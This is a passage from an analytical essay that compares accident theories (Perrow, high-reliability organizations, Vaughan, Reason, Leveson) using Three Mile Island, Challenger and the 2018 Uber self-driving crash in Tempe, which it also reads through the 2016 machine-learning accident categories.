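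Other investigations had named operator error as the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running, but asked why they hadn't. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had noticed that operators made the same mistake in an earlier accident. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, he urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. Regulators and manufacturers had meanwhile concentrated on the rupture of a huge pipe, which leaves no time for people to act, and neglected small leaks, where operators have time to make things worse. Given these deficiencies, the commission thought an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

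### Perrow's two dimensions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow also thought such accidents inevitable. The Kemeny Commission had listed faults that people could correct, but Perrow argued that some systems would produce accidents even if everyone corrected their faults and tried hard. He described these systems as interactively complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains complexity by comparing two factories. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls a linear system, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one step to warm an earlier step, so a fault in one can show up in the other. Complex systems also have parts that serve several purposes, and their operators have to rely on indirect information. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators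 inferred the reactor's condition from the pressurizer.

In a tightly coupled system, people can't delay steps, reorder them or make substitutions unless the designers provided for it. A university is loosely coupled, because if one teacher falls ill, another can take the class. Operators can't improvise like that when a reactor is losing its cooling water.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
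|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant, chemical plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | University |

When a system has both properties, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the operators could have handled any of the four separately. He calls the result a normal accident, or system accident, because it follows from the way the system is built, though he expects such accidents to be rare.

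Perrow does not think better management can easily prevent such accidents. In a complex system, only the people on the spot can make sense of an unexpected combination of faults, so they need freedom to act. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole, so it needs central command. An organization can hardly do both. He therefore recommends that societies abandon or sharply scale back the systems that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

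Perrow reserves the word "accident" for fairly large events. He divides a system into parts, units, subsystems and the whole. In a nuclear plant, a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit and the cooling system is a subsystem. If a failure damages only parts or a single unit, he calls it an incident, even if the plant has to stop. An accident is a failure in a subsystem or the whole system that damages more than one unit and disrupts the system's output. The stuck valve alone was an incident, which became an accident when the core was ruined. Perrow also distinguishes system accidents from the far more common component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to the next in a sequence designers could have anticipated.

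Three Mile Island is a slightly awkward example of Perrow's theory. He writes that in a pure system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong. But at Three Mile Island the supplier had left a warning unanswered for 13 months, and Perrow himself remarks that people at all levels of the operating company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He may be right that an accident would have happened anyway, but that cannot be confirmed from this case.

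### How a safety device can add risk

Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns. Perrow objects that each device is also another part that can fail or interact with the rest. A system of 10 parts has 45 possible pairs of parts. Adding two safety devices increases the number of parts by a fifth but the number of pairs by nearly half, to 66. In most pairs, the parts will never affect each other, but the engineers have to find the few pairs in which they might.

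One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. At Chernobyl in 1986, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. A backup can also lead people to take more risks because they expect it to protect them, as happened with the managers of the space shuttle program.

### Organizations that seldom have accidents

In the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began to study organizations that ran dangerous technology and had very few accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and the psychologist Karl Weick joined them. According to one recollection in *Organizing for Reliability*, the puzzle was that scholars assumed organizations learn by trial and error, but in some groups "the first error was the last trial", and the best of these groups were nearly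 free of error.

The Berkeley researchers called them high-reliability organizations. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, list the five attributes that Weick and his co-authors settled on:

- Preoccupation with failure. People treat a small slip as a sign that something larger may be wrong.
- Reluctance to simplify. They distrust the first convenient explanation.
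- Sensitivity to operations. Managers keep track of what is happening at the front line.
- Commitment to resilience. People expect surprises and practise recovering from them.
- Deference to those who know the work. In a crisis, decisions go to the people with the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank.

On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and an officer oversees them. Perrow distrusts this kind of redundancy, but the Berkeley group regarded it as one reason for the carriers' good record. Their answer to his dilemma about command was that the crew follows the navy's hierarchy on most matters, but authority moves down the ranks when things go wrong.

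### Eight years of warnings before Challenger

Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, a little over a minute after launch. All seven crew members died, as the Los Angeles Times recorded in *The Challenger* (1986). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found the cause in one of the two rocket boosters. Each booster consisted of steel sections, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Hot gas got past both rings in one joint and burned through to the hydrogen tank. The weather was the coldest in which NASA had prepared a shuttle for launch.

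The Rogers Commission traced the problem to a 1977 test. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor, expected the joint to close more tightly when the rocket fired, but the test showed it opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, which his superior John Miller signed. The first asked for a fix to prevent hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

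In 1980 NASA put the joint in a category for critical parts that have a backup, but acknowledged in the same document that the second ring might not seal once the rocket reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a main O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. Marshall's managers accepted in 1982 that the joint had no dependable backup, and in December they moved it to the category for parts without one, but the shuttles kept flying. As the damage continued, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

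On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold might harden the rubber and lead to disaster. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the company's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. The Rogers Commission noted with some surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

### Turner's incubation period and Vaughan's normalization of deviance

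Eight years before Challenger, the British sociologist Barry Turner described a similar pattern in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on British public inquiries. He called the months or years before a disaster its incubation period, when events that contradict an organization's beliefs about its hazards accumulate and people overlook or misread them. Turner gave several reasons. A more obvious problem may hold everyone's attention, as the rupture of huge pipes did before Three Mile Island. The organization may dismiss outsiders' complaints, or different people may each hold a piece of the information without putting the pieces together. Eventually some event sets off the disaster and reveals the pattern.

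Challenger had an incubation period of a little over eight years, counting from the 1977 test, but people had noticed the danger during that time. Ray understood the problem with the joint and described it in writing. Turner's theory explains well how knowledge gets lost between people, but it is less help in explaining why the shuttle managers kept flying after they had seen the damaged O-rings.

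Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, tried to explain this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) as a process she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers see something that departs from how the design should work, such as a scorched ring. They analyse it, conclude that the risk is acceptable, and record the decision through the proper procedure. The shuttle flies and comes back. The next scorched ring falls within experience, and accepting a slightly worse one requires only a slightly larger allowance. Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

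A run of successes can seem better evidence than it is. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle program. Suppose that each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of ending in disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

$$\left(\frac{24}{25}\right)^{24} \approx 0.38.$$

A shuttle with a risk this high would therefore have had no accidents up to that point more than a third of the time.

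The crew at Three Mile Island went through a small version of the same process. Under one of their procedures, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe behind the relief valve indicated an open valve. The pipe normally ran hot because some valve leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of about 198°F and just over 200°F. During the accident the pipe reached 285°F, and the crew dismissed it as leftover heat.

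Perrow would not call Challenger a normal accident. He writes that designers, managers and workers made large mistakes, and that the accident was clearly avoidable. Vaughan, by contrast, thinks the trouble was that the decisions looked reasonable to the people making them. If Perrow is right, one remedy would be for NASA to look for more careful managers, but Vaughan's account gives little reason to expect that new people under the same procedures would have acted differently.

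### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Vaughan explains how a group gets used to danger. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen was more interested in what pushes a group towards it. In a 1997 paper, he pictured an organization as working inside a space with three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers are under steady pressure from costs, and workers constantly look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push the organization away from the first two boundaries and towards the third, which is much harder to see, so people often learn where it is by crossing it.

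Rasmussen applied this to the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design and operation, the harbour, cargo, passengers and the timetable. Each decision could make sense to the group that made it, but no group could see how its choices would combine with the others'.

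The importance of the last mistake before a disaster therefore depends on how close the system already was to the boundary. Forgetting to close the doors matters a great deal on a ferry that has drifted there, and much less on one whose crew has time to check. Leveson and colleagues conclude that if one event had not triggered such a loss, another would have. As an example of the pressure employees can face, they describe a screensaver that NASA gave its shuttle employees before Columbia was lost in 2003. It counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station.

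### Reason's barriers

The British psychologist James Reason compared the defences of a dangerous system to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from what he called active failures, meaning errors by pilots, operators and others at the front line. Others are latent holes, which come from decisions about design, staffing or maintenance and may go unnoticed for years.

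Suppose a plant has four barriers, and each fails 1 time in 10 when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001,$$

or 1 time in 10,000. Now add a shared cause that disables all four barriers 1 time in 100. One maintenance team might service all of them and make the same mistake on each. The probability becomes

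$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0101,$$

which is about 1 in 100. The plant is about a hundred times less safe than its engineers thought, even though each barrier looks almost as good as before when they test it alone. A fifth barrier of the same kind would hardly help. It would divide the independent part by ten and leave the shared part as it was.

Challenger's second O-ring was a backup for the first, but both depended on the joint staying tight, and the joint opened under pressure. According to Leveson and colleagues, the apparent backup also did harm by helping to convince managers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch.

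Reason's model is useful for analysing defences that people can list, but less useful when every component works and the harm comes from how the components interact.

### Leveson's control loops

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 although no component had failed. Lowering the spacecraft's legs produced a brief false signal in a sensor, as expected. The software's designers had understood this signal to mean touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

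Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a model for such cases in 2004. She argued that common accident models assumed an uncontrolled release of energy, while modern systems could also cause losses through missing or incorrect information. In her model, STAMP, safety is a problem of control. Engineers first state a constraint, such as "water must always cover the core". They then look at the loop that is supposed to enforce it:

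1. A controller, either a person or a program, has a process model, meaning a picture of the state of the thing under control.
2. It uses this picture to choose a control action.
3. The action changes the process.
4. Feedback about the change comes back through sensors or reports, and the controller updates its picture.

The operators at Three Mile Island believed the coolant loop had plenty of water in it, and the pressurizer gauge supported that belief. They therefore chose actions that would have made sense for a full loop, but were wrong because the loop was leaking. Accident analysts therefore have to find out how the controller's beliefs came to differ from the facts.

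STPA, the hazard analysis method that goes with the model, examines each control action before any accident has happened. An action can be unsafe in four ways, and Three Mile Island supplies an example of each:

| How a control action can be unsafe | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The operators did not close the second valve behind the leaking one |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | They drained water out of the loop |
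| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Emergency water reached the steam generators only after eight minutes, because two valves were shut |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | They cut back the emergency pumps within minutes |

There are also control loops above the control room. A company's managers control its engineers through budgets and rules, and receive reports in return. A regulator does the same with the company. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox sent useful feedback about what operators do during a leak, and the company changed nothing. In STAMP, this is the same kind of failure as a sensor reading that never reaches the pilot.

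Leveson and colleagues criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability school for confusing safety with reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires. A plant can reliably make chemicals while it poisons its neighbours, and the Mars lander was lost even though every part was reliable. If accidents can happen without any component failing, backup components cannot prevent them all. Engineers can often do better by removing the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, or by simplifying the design.

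They also think that Perrow classifies whole industries when he should look at particular designs. He puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Mining, which he considers linear, has always been dangerous. These examples are fair, but the example of chemical plants is mistaken. They count the plants as manufacturing, which Perrow puts in his safest group, and point to the plants' high accident rates. Perrow puts chemical plants in the dangerous group, so those accident rates support him.

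One objection to the high-reliability school is that it studied only organizations with good records, so it cannot tell whether their habits produced those records. Organizations with bad records may have the same habits. The cases were also unusually favourable. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can easily postpone flying in bad weather. In the school's famous example, a sailor may stop a carrier landing, which can only make things safer. But a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may come too close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, and needs information about the whole airport to know whether that will happen. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also conclude that the school's findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

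### Agreement and conflict

All these theorists look past the person who made the last mistake to earlier conditions in the design of the system or in the organization around it. They expect the next person in the same position to do much the same thing. Most of them also hesitate to treat a long period without accidents as a sign of safety, since danger can grow in the meantime.

To prevent accidents, Perrow would give up some technologies, while the high-reliability researchers would run them with better habits and Leveson would redesign them. Their dispute about redundancy is partly a misunderstanding. Leveson and colleagues point out that three sailors checking one setting protect against a slip by one of them, whereas Perrow is worried about design errors, which a second copy of the same design repeats. They disagree more fundamentally about whether accidents are inevitable. Perrow thinks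 that nobody can anticipate every interaction in a complex system. Leveson accepts this, but answers that engineers choose how complex to make the system. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, so that there is time to correct a mistake in one place before it spreads.

### Can the theories predict anything?

An incubation period is easy to find once an accident has happened. Perrow describes how inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe and then, when it had an accident shortly afterwards, called the plant an accident waiting to happen. More generally, he writes, investigators who find two conditions after an accident blame both, but nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

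Perrow wrote in a footnote to *Normal Accidents* that he may have judged some systems to be complex and tightly coupled partly because he had a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, the theory's fit with the accident record is partly circular. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, or when. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected alarming near misses with American nuclear weapons and concluded that they supported Perrow over the high-reliability school. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could equally be evidence of a robust system, since no weapon went off.

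Even the accidents that seem to confirm Perrow's theory are doubtful examples of it. Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that none of Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill was truly a system accident, though MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) claimed that all four had borne out his warnings "perfectly".

Perrow's defence is that catastrophes are rare because several conditions must coincide. At Bhopal in India in 1984, a leak from a chemical plant killed thousands of people, but only because a large amount of poison, the wind and a sleeping, unwarned population came together. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, none of which had the other conditions. This explanation makes the lack of frequent disasters less damaging to his theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute,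 because a decade without disasters would fit it too. Perrow's footnote suggests a better test, in which researchers would use stricter definitions to classify systems he had not considered, then compare the results with the accident records. The test would be more convincing if they did not know the records beforehand.

Leveson replies that an engineer can use a theory without forecasting when an accident will happen. STPA produces a list of unsafe actions that a team can check against the design. Her group also modelled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, and found that rushing development would improve the schedule by less than 2% while making the design much less safe, because the engineers would have to redo so much work. These results depend on the model's assumptions. Better evidence comes from the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which enforces strict rules to keep submarine hulls watertight.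 When Leveson and colleagues wrote, the navy had lost no submarine through a failed hull in the program's 45 years. They warn against expecting the same elsewhere, since a submarine crew hardly ever has a reason to sacrifice a watertight hull for another goal.

The clearest predictions before both accidents came from people who knew the equipment and used no accident theory. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators would switch off the emergency cooling, and Ray warned of a hot gas leak. A theory of organizations could have given managers a reason to treat an unanswered memo as a hazard in itself, although it could not have predicted which valve or joint would fail.

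### What counts as an accident

Leveson and colleagues define an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Three Mile Island qualifies because of its financial cost, which the Kemeny Commission put at $1 billion to $2 billion, even though radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Perrow's definition is narrower in that it requires damage to the system itself. As Leveson and colleagues point out, hundreds of people could die in an event he would not have to call an accident.

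In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined accidents in a way that required poor design as well as harm. Challenger was not a learning system, but their definition can still be tried on it. The explosion would count as an accident because the joint was poorly designed. But the unanswered memos and the growing tolerance for damaged O-rings were not part of the design, so an investigator who looked only for design errors could find the faulty joint and look no further.

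## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018, read in both vocabularies

Unlike Challenger, the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg carried a learning system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, she was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk (KPBS 2019), when the car hit her. Insurance Journal (2019) described her death as the first in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. Writers on AI risk soon used the crash to argue that the technical idea of an accident was too narrow, and the evidence is good enough to check their arguments.

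The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the drive from the car's data and from video of the woman in the driver's seat.

### From first detection to impact

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software was driving it at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

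| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternately none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
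| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. It would normally expect a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. Comparing two sightings a second apart would have shown her moving a few feet across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her on the right, the direction she was walking.

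### Why the car did not brake

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a need for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very sudden change in braking. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such moments to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. During the pause, the software checked that the hazard was real and the operator could take over, though no sound alerted her.

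After the pause, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres left. Even with the full permitted braking from the first instant, it would have needed

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}$$

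to stop. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the pause, which was widely criticized, would have changed little on its own. Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second. On a rough calculation, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Most of the useful braking time had already passed while the software was mispredicting her path.

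Volvo had equipped the car with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain also tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

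### The operator and her supervisors

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and she braked afterwards. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

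The test car's safety operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. After many such trips, people tend to monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. Improving the software can therefore make the person watching it less useful.

Uber prohibited phones and filmed its operators. Its managers could review the film only afterwards, and they rarely did unless someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed film of this operator before the crash.

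Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person and gave the operator in the driver's seat a tablet to do this job, which allowed the company to run more test cars.

### The wording of the probable cause

The NTSB released its documents about two weeks before it met to decide the cause, and news reports concentrated on the software. Fortune (2019), for example, quoted the finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The board's final statement of probable cause put the operator first, citing her failure to monitor both "the driving environment" and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone".

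The board then listed three contributing failures at Uber:

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures";
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators";
- a lack of "adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency".

It described all three as "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also named Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

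The website Visual Expert complains that this wording puts the blame on the operator and ignores the contributing factors. The complaint is fair about the first sentence, the one most people will remember, but not about the report as a whole. Eleven of its 19 findings concern Uber's design and management, including later improvements, and two concern the operator's inattention. All six recommendations are addressed to Uber, government agencies or an association of state officials.

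Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added a statement that the event "was not an accident". He reserved the word for things nobody can foresee, and he thought this crash was predictable except for its time and place. Safety engineers would still call it an accident because someone died. But his objection does apply to the looser 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, which requires "unexpected results", because Uber had trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

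### The crash as a machine learning accident

Herzberg's death clearly counts as an accident under the main 2016 definition, because the harm was unintended and poor design helped cause it. Three of the 2016 problems seem to apply.

Distributional shift would explain the changing classifications. Someone pushing a bicycle across the middle of a road at night looks like neither an ordinary pedestrian nor an ordinary cyclist, and the software may have had few similar examples to learn from. Two possible repairs are to collect more examples and to make the software act cautiously when it is unsure. Herzberg's classification changed at least five times in 4.4 seconds, and a rule to slow down for objects whose classification keeps changing would have needed no new data.

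But the NTSB report does not describe the training data, so we cannot tell from it whether the data lacked such cases. Uber's cars had certainly encountered jaywalkers before. They had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. The clearer fault was that the software did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. Amodei and colleagues put "an insufficiently expressive model" in the same group of failures as poor training data, and the insufficiently expressive model fits the known facts better. The repair is to add the missing goal, as Uber later did.

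Safe exploration fits the crash if one treats Uber as the learner. The car in Tempe was running one fixed version of the software, and Uber was using public roads to find out where that version failed. The remedy in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is to explore in a simulator, or only where the agent can recover from a mistake. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a maximum of 25 mph.

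The lower speed matters because it can let the car stop in time. Suppose a car gets 1.2 seconds' warning, may brake at up to 7 m/s², and can increase its braking by 20 m/s² each second, the faster rate that Uber adopted after the crash. At 45 mph it has 24 metres in which to stop but needs about 32, while at 25 mph it has 13 metres and needs about 11.

Scalable oversight is the least comfortable fit. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with human judgement that is "reliable but sparse". In Tempe a person was supposed to be watching all the time, but she was unreliable. The idea of using a cheap signal in place of constant checking does apply to her managers, who could not have watched every hour of film. They could have looked at a few random moments. If an operator looks down 34% of the time, the chance that ten random moments all show her watching the road is

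$$0.66^{10} \approx 0.016.$$

Ten still pictures from this trip would almost certainly have shown at least one downward glance, and probably three or four, enough reason for a manager to look further. Uber already had the cameras and could afford the check. The 2016 vocabulary leads to a good repair, but it describes the problem as one of cost, which hardly explains why Uber's managers looked so rarely.

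### The crash as an organizational accident

An investigator who thinks in terms of Reason's barriers would list the defences that could have saved Herzberg and ask why each was missing.

| Barrier | State on the night | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's emergency braking | Paused, then did not brake hard | Uber feared false alarms |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | It interfered with Uber's system |
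| Second person in the car | Absent | Uber had given the task to the operator |
| Operator | Looking at her phone | Complacency, with few checks |
| Review of the film | Nobody had reviewed hers | Managers usually waited for a report |
| State approval | Not required | Arizona asked for no application if a car had an operator |

Uber had an understandable reason for each of the first three decisions. But all three made the car more dependent on the operator, and nobody at Uber had the job of considering them together. The unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Because several defences depended on the operator, one lapse of attention defeated them all at once, which is the kind of shared cause Reason warns about in his model.

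Uber also failed to share knowledge internally. Its trainers had operators practise on a closed course where motorized dummies played jaywalkers, but its software did not include jaywalking among pedestrians' possible goals. Turner found the same kind of failure in the disasters he studied.

The evidence for drift is weaker. Removing the second person clearly made the tests more dangerous, and uneventful trips may have made the decision easier to justify, as Landsberg thought. But the NTSB did not document a series of growing concessions like the one over Challenger's O-rings. Some of the rules, such as the one on drug tests, may never have worked properly.

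Leveson's control loops show where feedback was missing. The software's model of the road was wrong because it discarded Herzberg's past positions. The operator got no alert when the one-second pause began, though Uber was relying on her to act at that moment. Her managers did not watch the footage they had. Among the regulators above Uber, Arizona received no application from the company, and the federal vehicle safety agency invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor evaluated them.

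This analysis leads to a different list of repairs:

- Put a second person back in the car.
- Monitor the operator's gaze during the drive, and alert both her and her supervisor when she looks away.
- Keep Volvo's braking on. Uber and Volvo managed this after the crash by changing the radar frequencies and deciding which system's commands take priority.
- Set up a safety department that does not answer to the development team, and let any employee ask for a halt to testing.
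- Require developers to submit a safety plan, and have experts evaluate it before testing starts.

Uber made the changes within its power. The NTSB recommended the last change to Arizona, which had not acted by the time of the report. The investigators reached many of these conclusions without citing the accident theorists Perrow, Reason, Vaughan or Leveson, though they did cite psychologists on automation and a British committee on nuclear safety.

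### Raji and Dobbe's four cases

Raji and Dobbe place Uber's crash and the Tesla crash in Florida under safe exploration, because both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. They examine side effects through a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that exposed customers' private viewing records. The harm came from a decision people at Netflix made about data, so penalizing an agent's side effects could not have prevented it.

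Their fourth case, IBM's Watson for cancer treatment, supports the technical categories more than they acknowledge. American regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four patients were too few to change Watson's recommendations. This looks like distributional shift of the kind that breaks the covariate shift assumption, since the patients were the same as before but the right treatment for them had changed.

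Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study errors in engineering practice, including integration and maintenance, as well as flaws in a theoretical design. They add that researchers should test their lists of safety problems against real cases and consider everyone a system affects, not only whether it does what its designers intended.

The first conclusion fits Tempe well, because the conflict between Uber's and Volvo's radars was an integration problem, which is not one of the five problems in the 2016 paper. The third conclusion also fits, because Arizona required no application from Uber, so no official had to weigh the risk to pedestrians.

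Raji and Dobbe's summary of the investigation is less accurate. They write that the NTSB declared Uber's inadequate safety culture the "official cause", but the NTSB named the operator's failure as the probable cause and treated the culture as the source of three contributing factors. They also suggest that managers could notify operators who needed to react, but until the crash managers could only review film later. These errors make the finding sound more purely organizational than it was, but they do not overturn the argument, because the board did trace Uber's contribution to its culture.

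### Zwetsloot and Dafoe on career and market pressure

In February 2019, nine months before the final report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained the crash in terms of incentives in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They wrote that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the case to argue for a structural view of AI risk alongside accidents and misuse.

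The final report complicates the first part of this account. The car detected an object in time, but the software did not classify it as being in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the permitted braking to prevent the collision. "The emergency brake" also refers to two systems. Uber's software paused before braking because of false alarms, while Volvo's system was off because of technical interference.

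The NTSB made no finding about careers, competitors or the chief executive. That doesn't refute Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because the technical reasons came from Uber and Volvo, and an engineer may worry about false alarms partly because of how they look in a demonstration. The best support for their argument in the report is Uber's statement that operating with one person per car let it run more cars. This shows that Uber wanted to test on a larger scale, but the link to market pressure is still a plausible guess.

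### What the technical reading catches

The organizational reading explains why so few safeguards protected Herzberg from a software error, but it does not identify what the error was. Someone had to read the data and notice that the software erased an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. This explains how the car could track Herzberg for over five seconds without predicting that she would cross its path.

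It also led to a quick repair. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its software from September 2018, six months after the crash, recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, with no help from the operator. Uber ran this test itself on a scene it knew, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle other dangers. By contrast, Uber expected to take four to five years to put its new safety management system fully in place.

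A technical fault is also easier to pin down than an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB cited Uber's neglect of drug tests as evidence of its culture, although it found that drugs had not affected the operator. The missed tests may well indicate a careless company, but they do not explain this crash. Most of the organizational repairs to the car's supervision also assume that someone is sitting in it. Developers eventually want to remove that person, and the software must then predict a pedestrian's path correctly by itself. A safety department could help with this only if someone there asked what the software did with an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object.

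## The 2019 essay on accidents, misuse and structure

By February 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the crash in Tempe, people who worked on AI risk commonly divided it into accidents, in which an AI system did something its makers had not intended, and misuse, in which a person used the system to do wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a third perspective, which they called structural, for risks that come from incentives and competition. People then tended to class organizational causes as structural, although accident theorists had always studied them as causes of accidents.

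### How accidents and misuse became a pair

Holden Karnofsky used the terms "misuse risks" and "accident risks" in May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, while explaining why the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, would make AI a major priority that year. In his account, the misuse risk was that AI could speed up the development of very powerful technologies, which terrorists or authoritarians might then get hold of. The accident risk was that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal, fail to notice that its situation had changed, or go wrong for some other technical reason.

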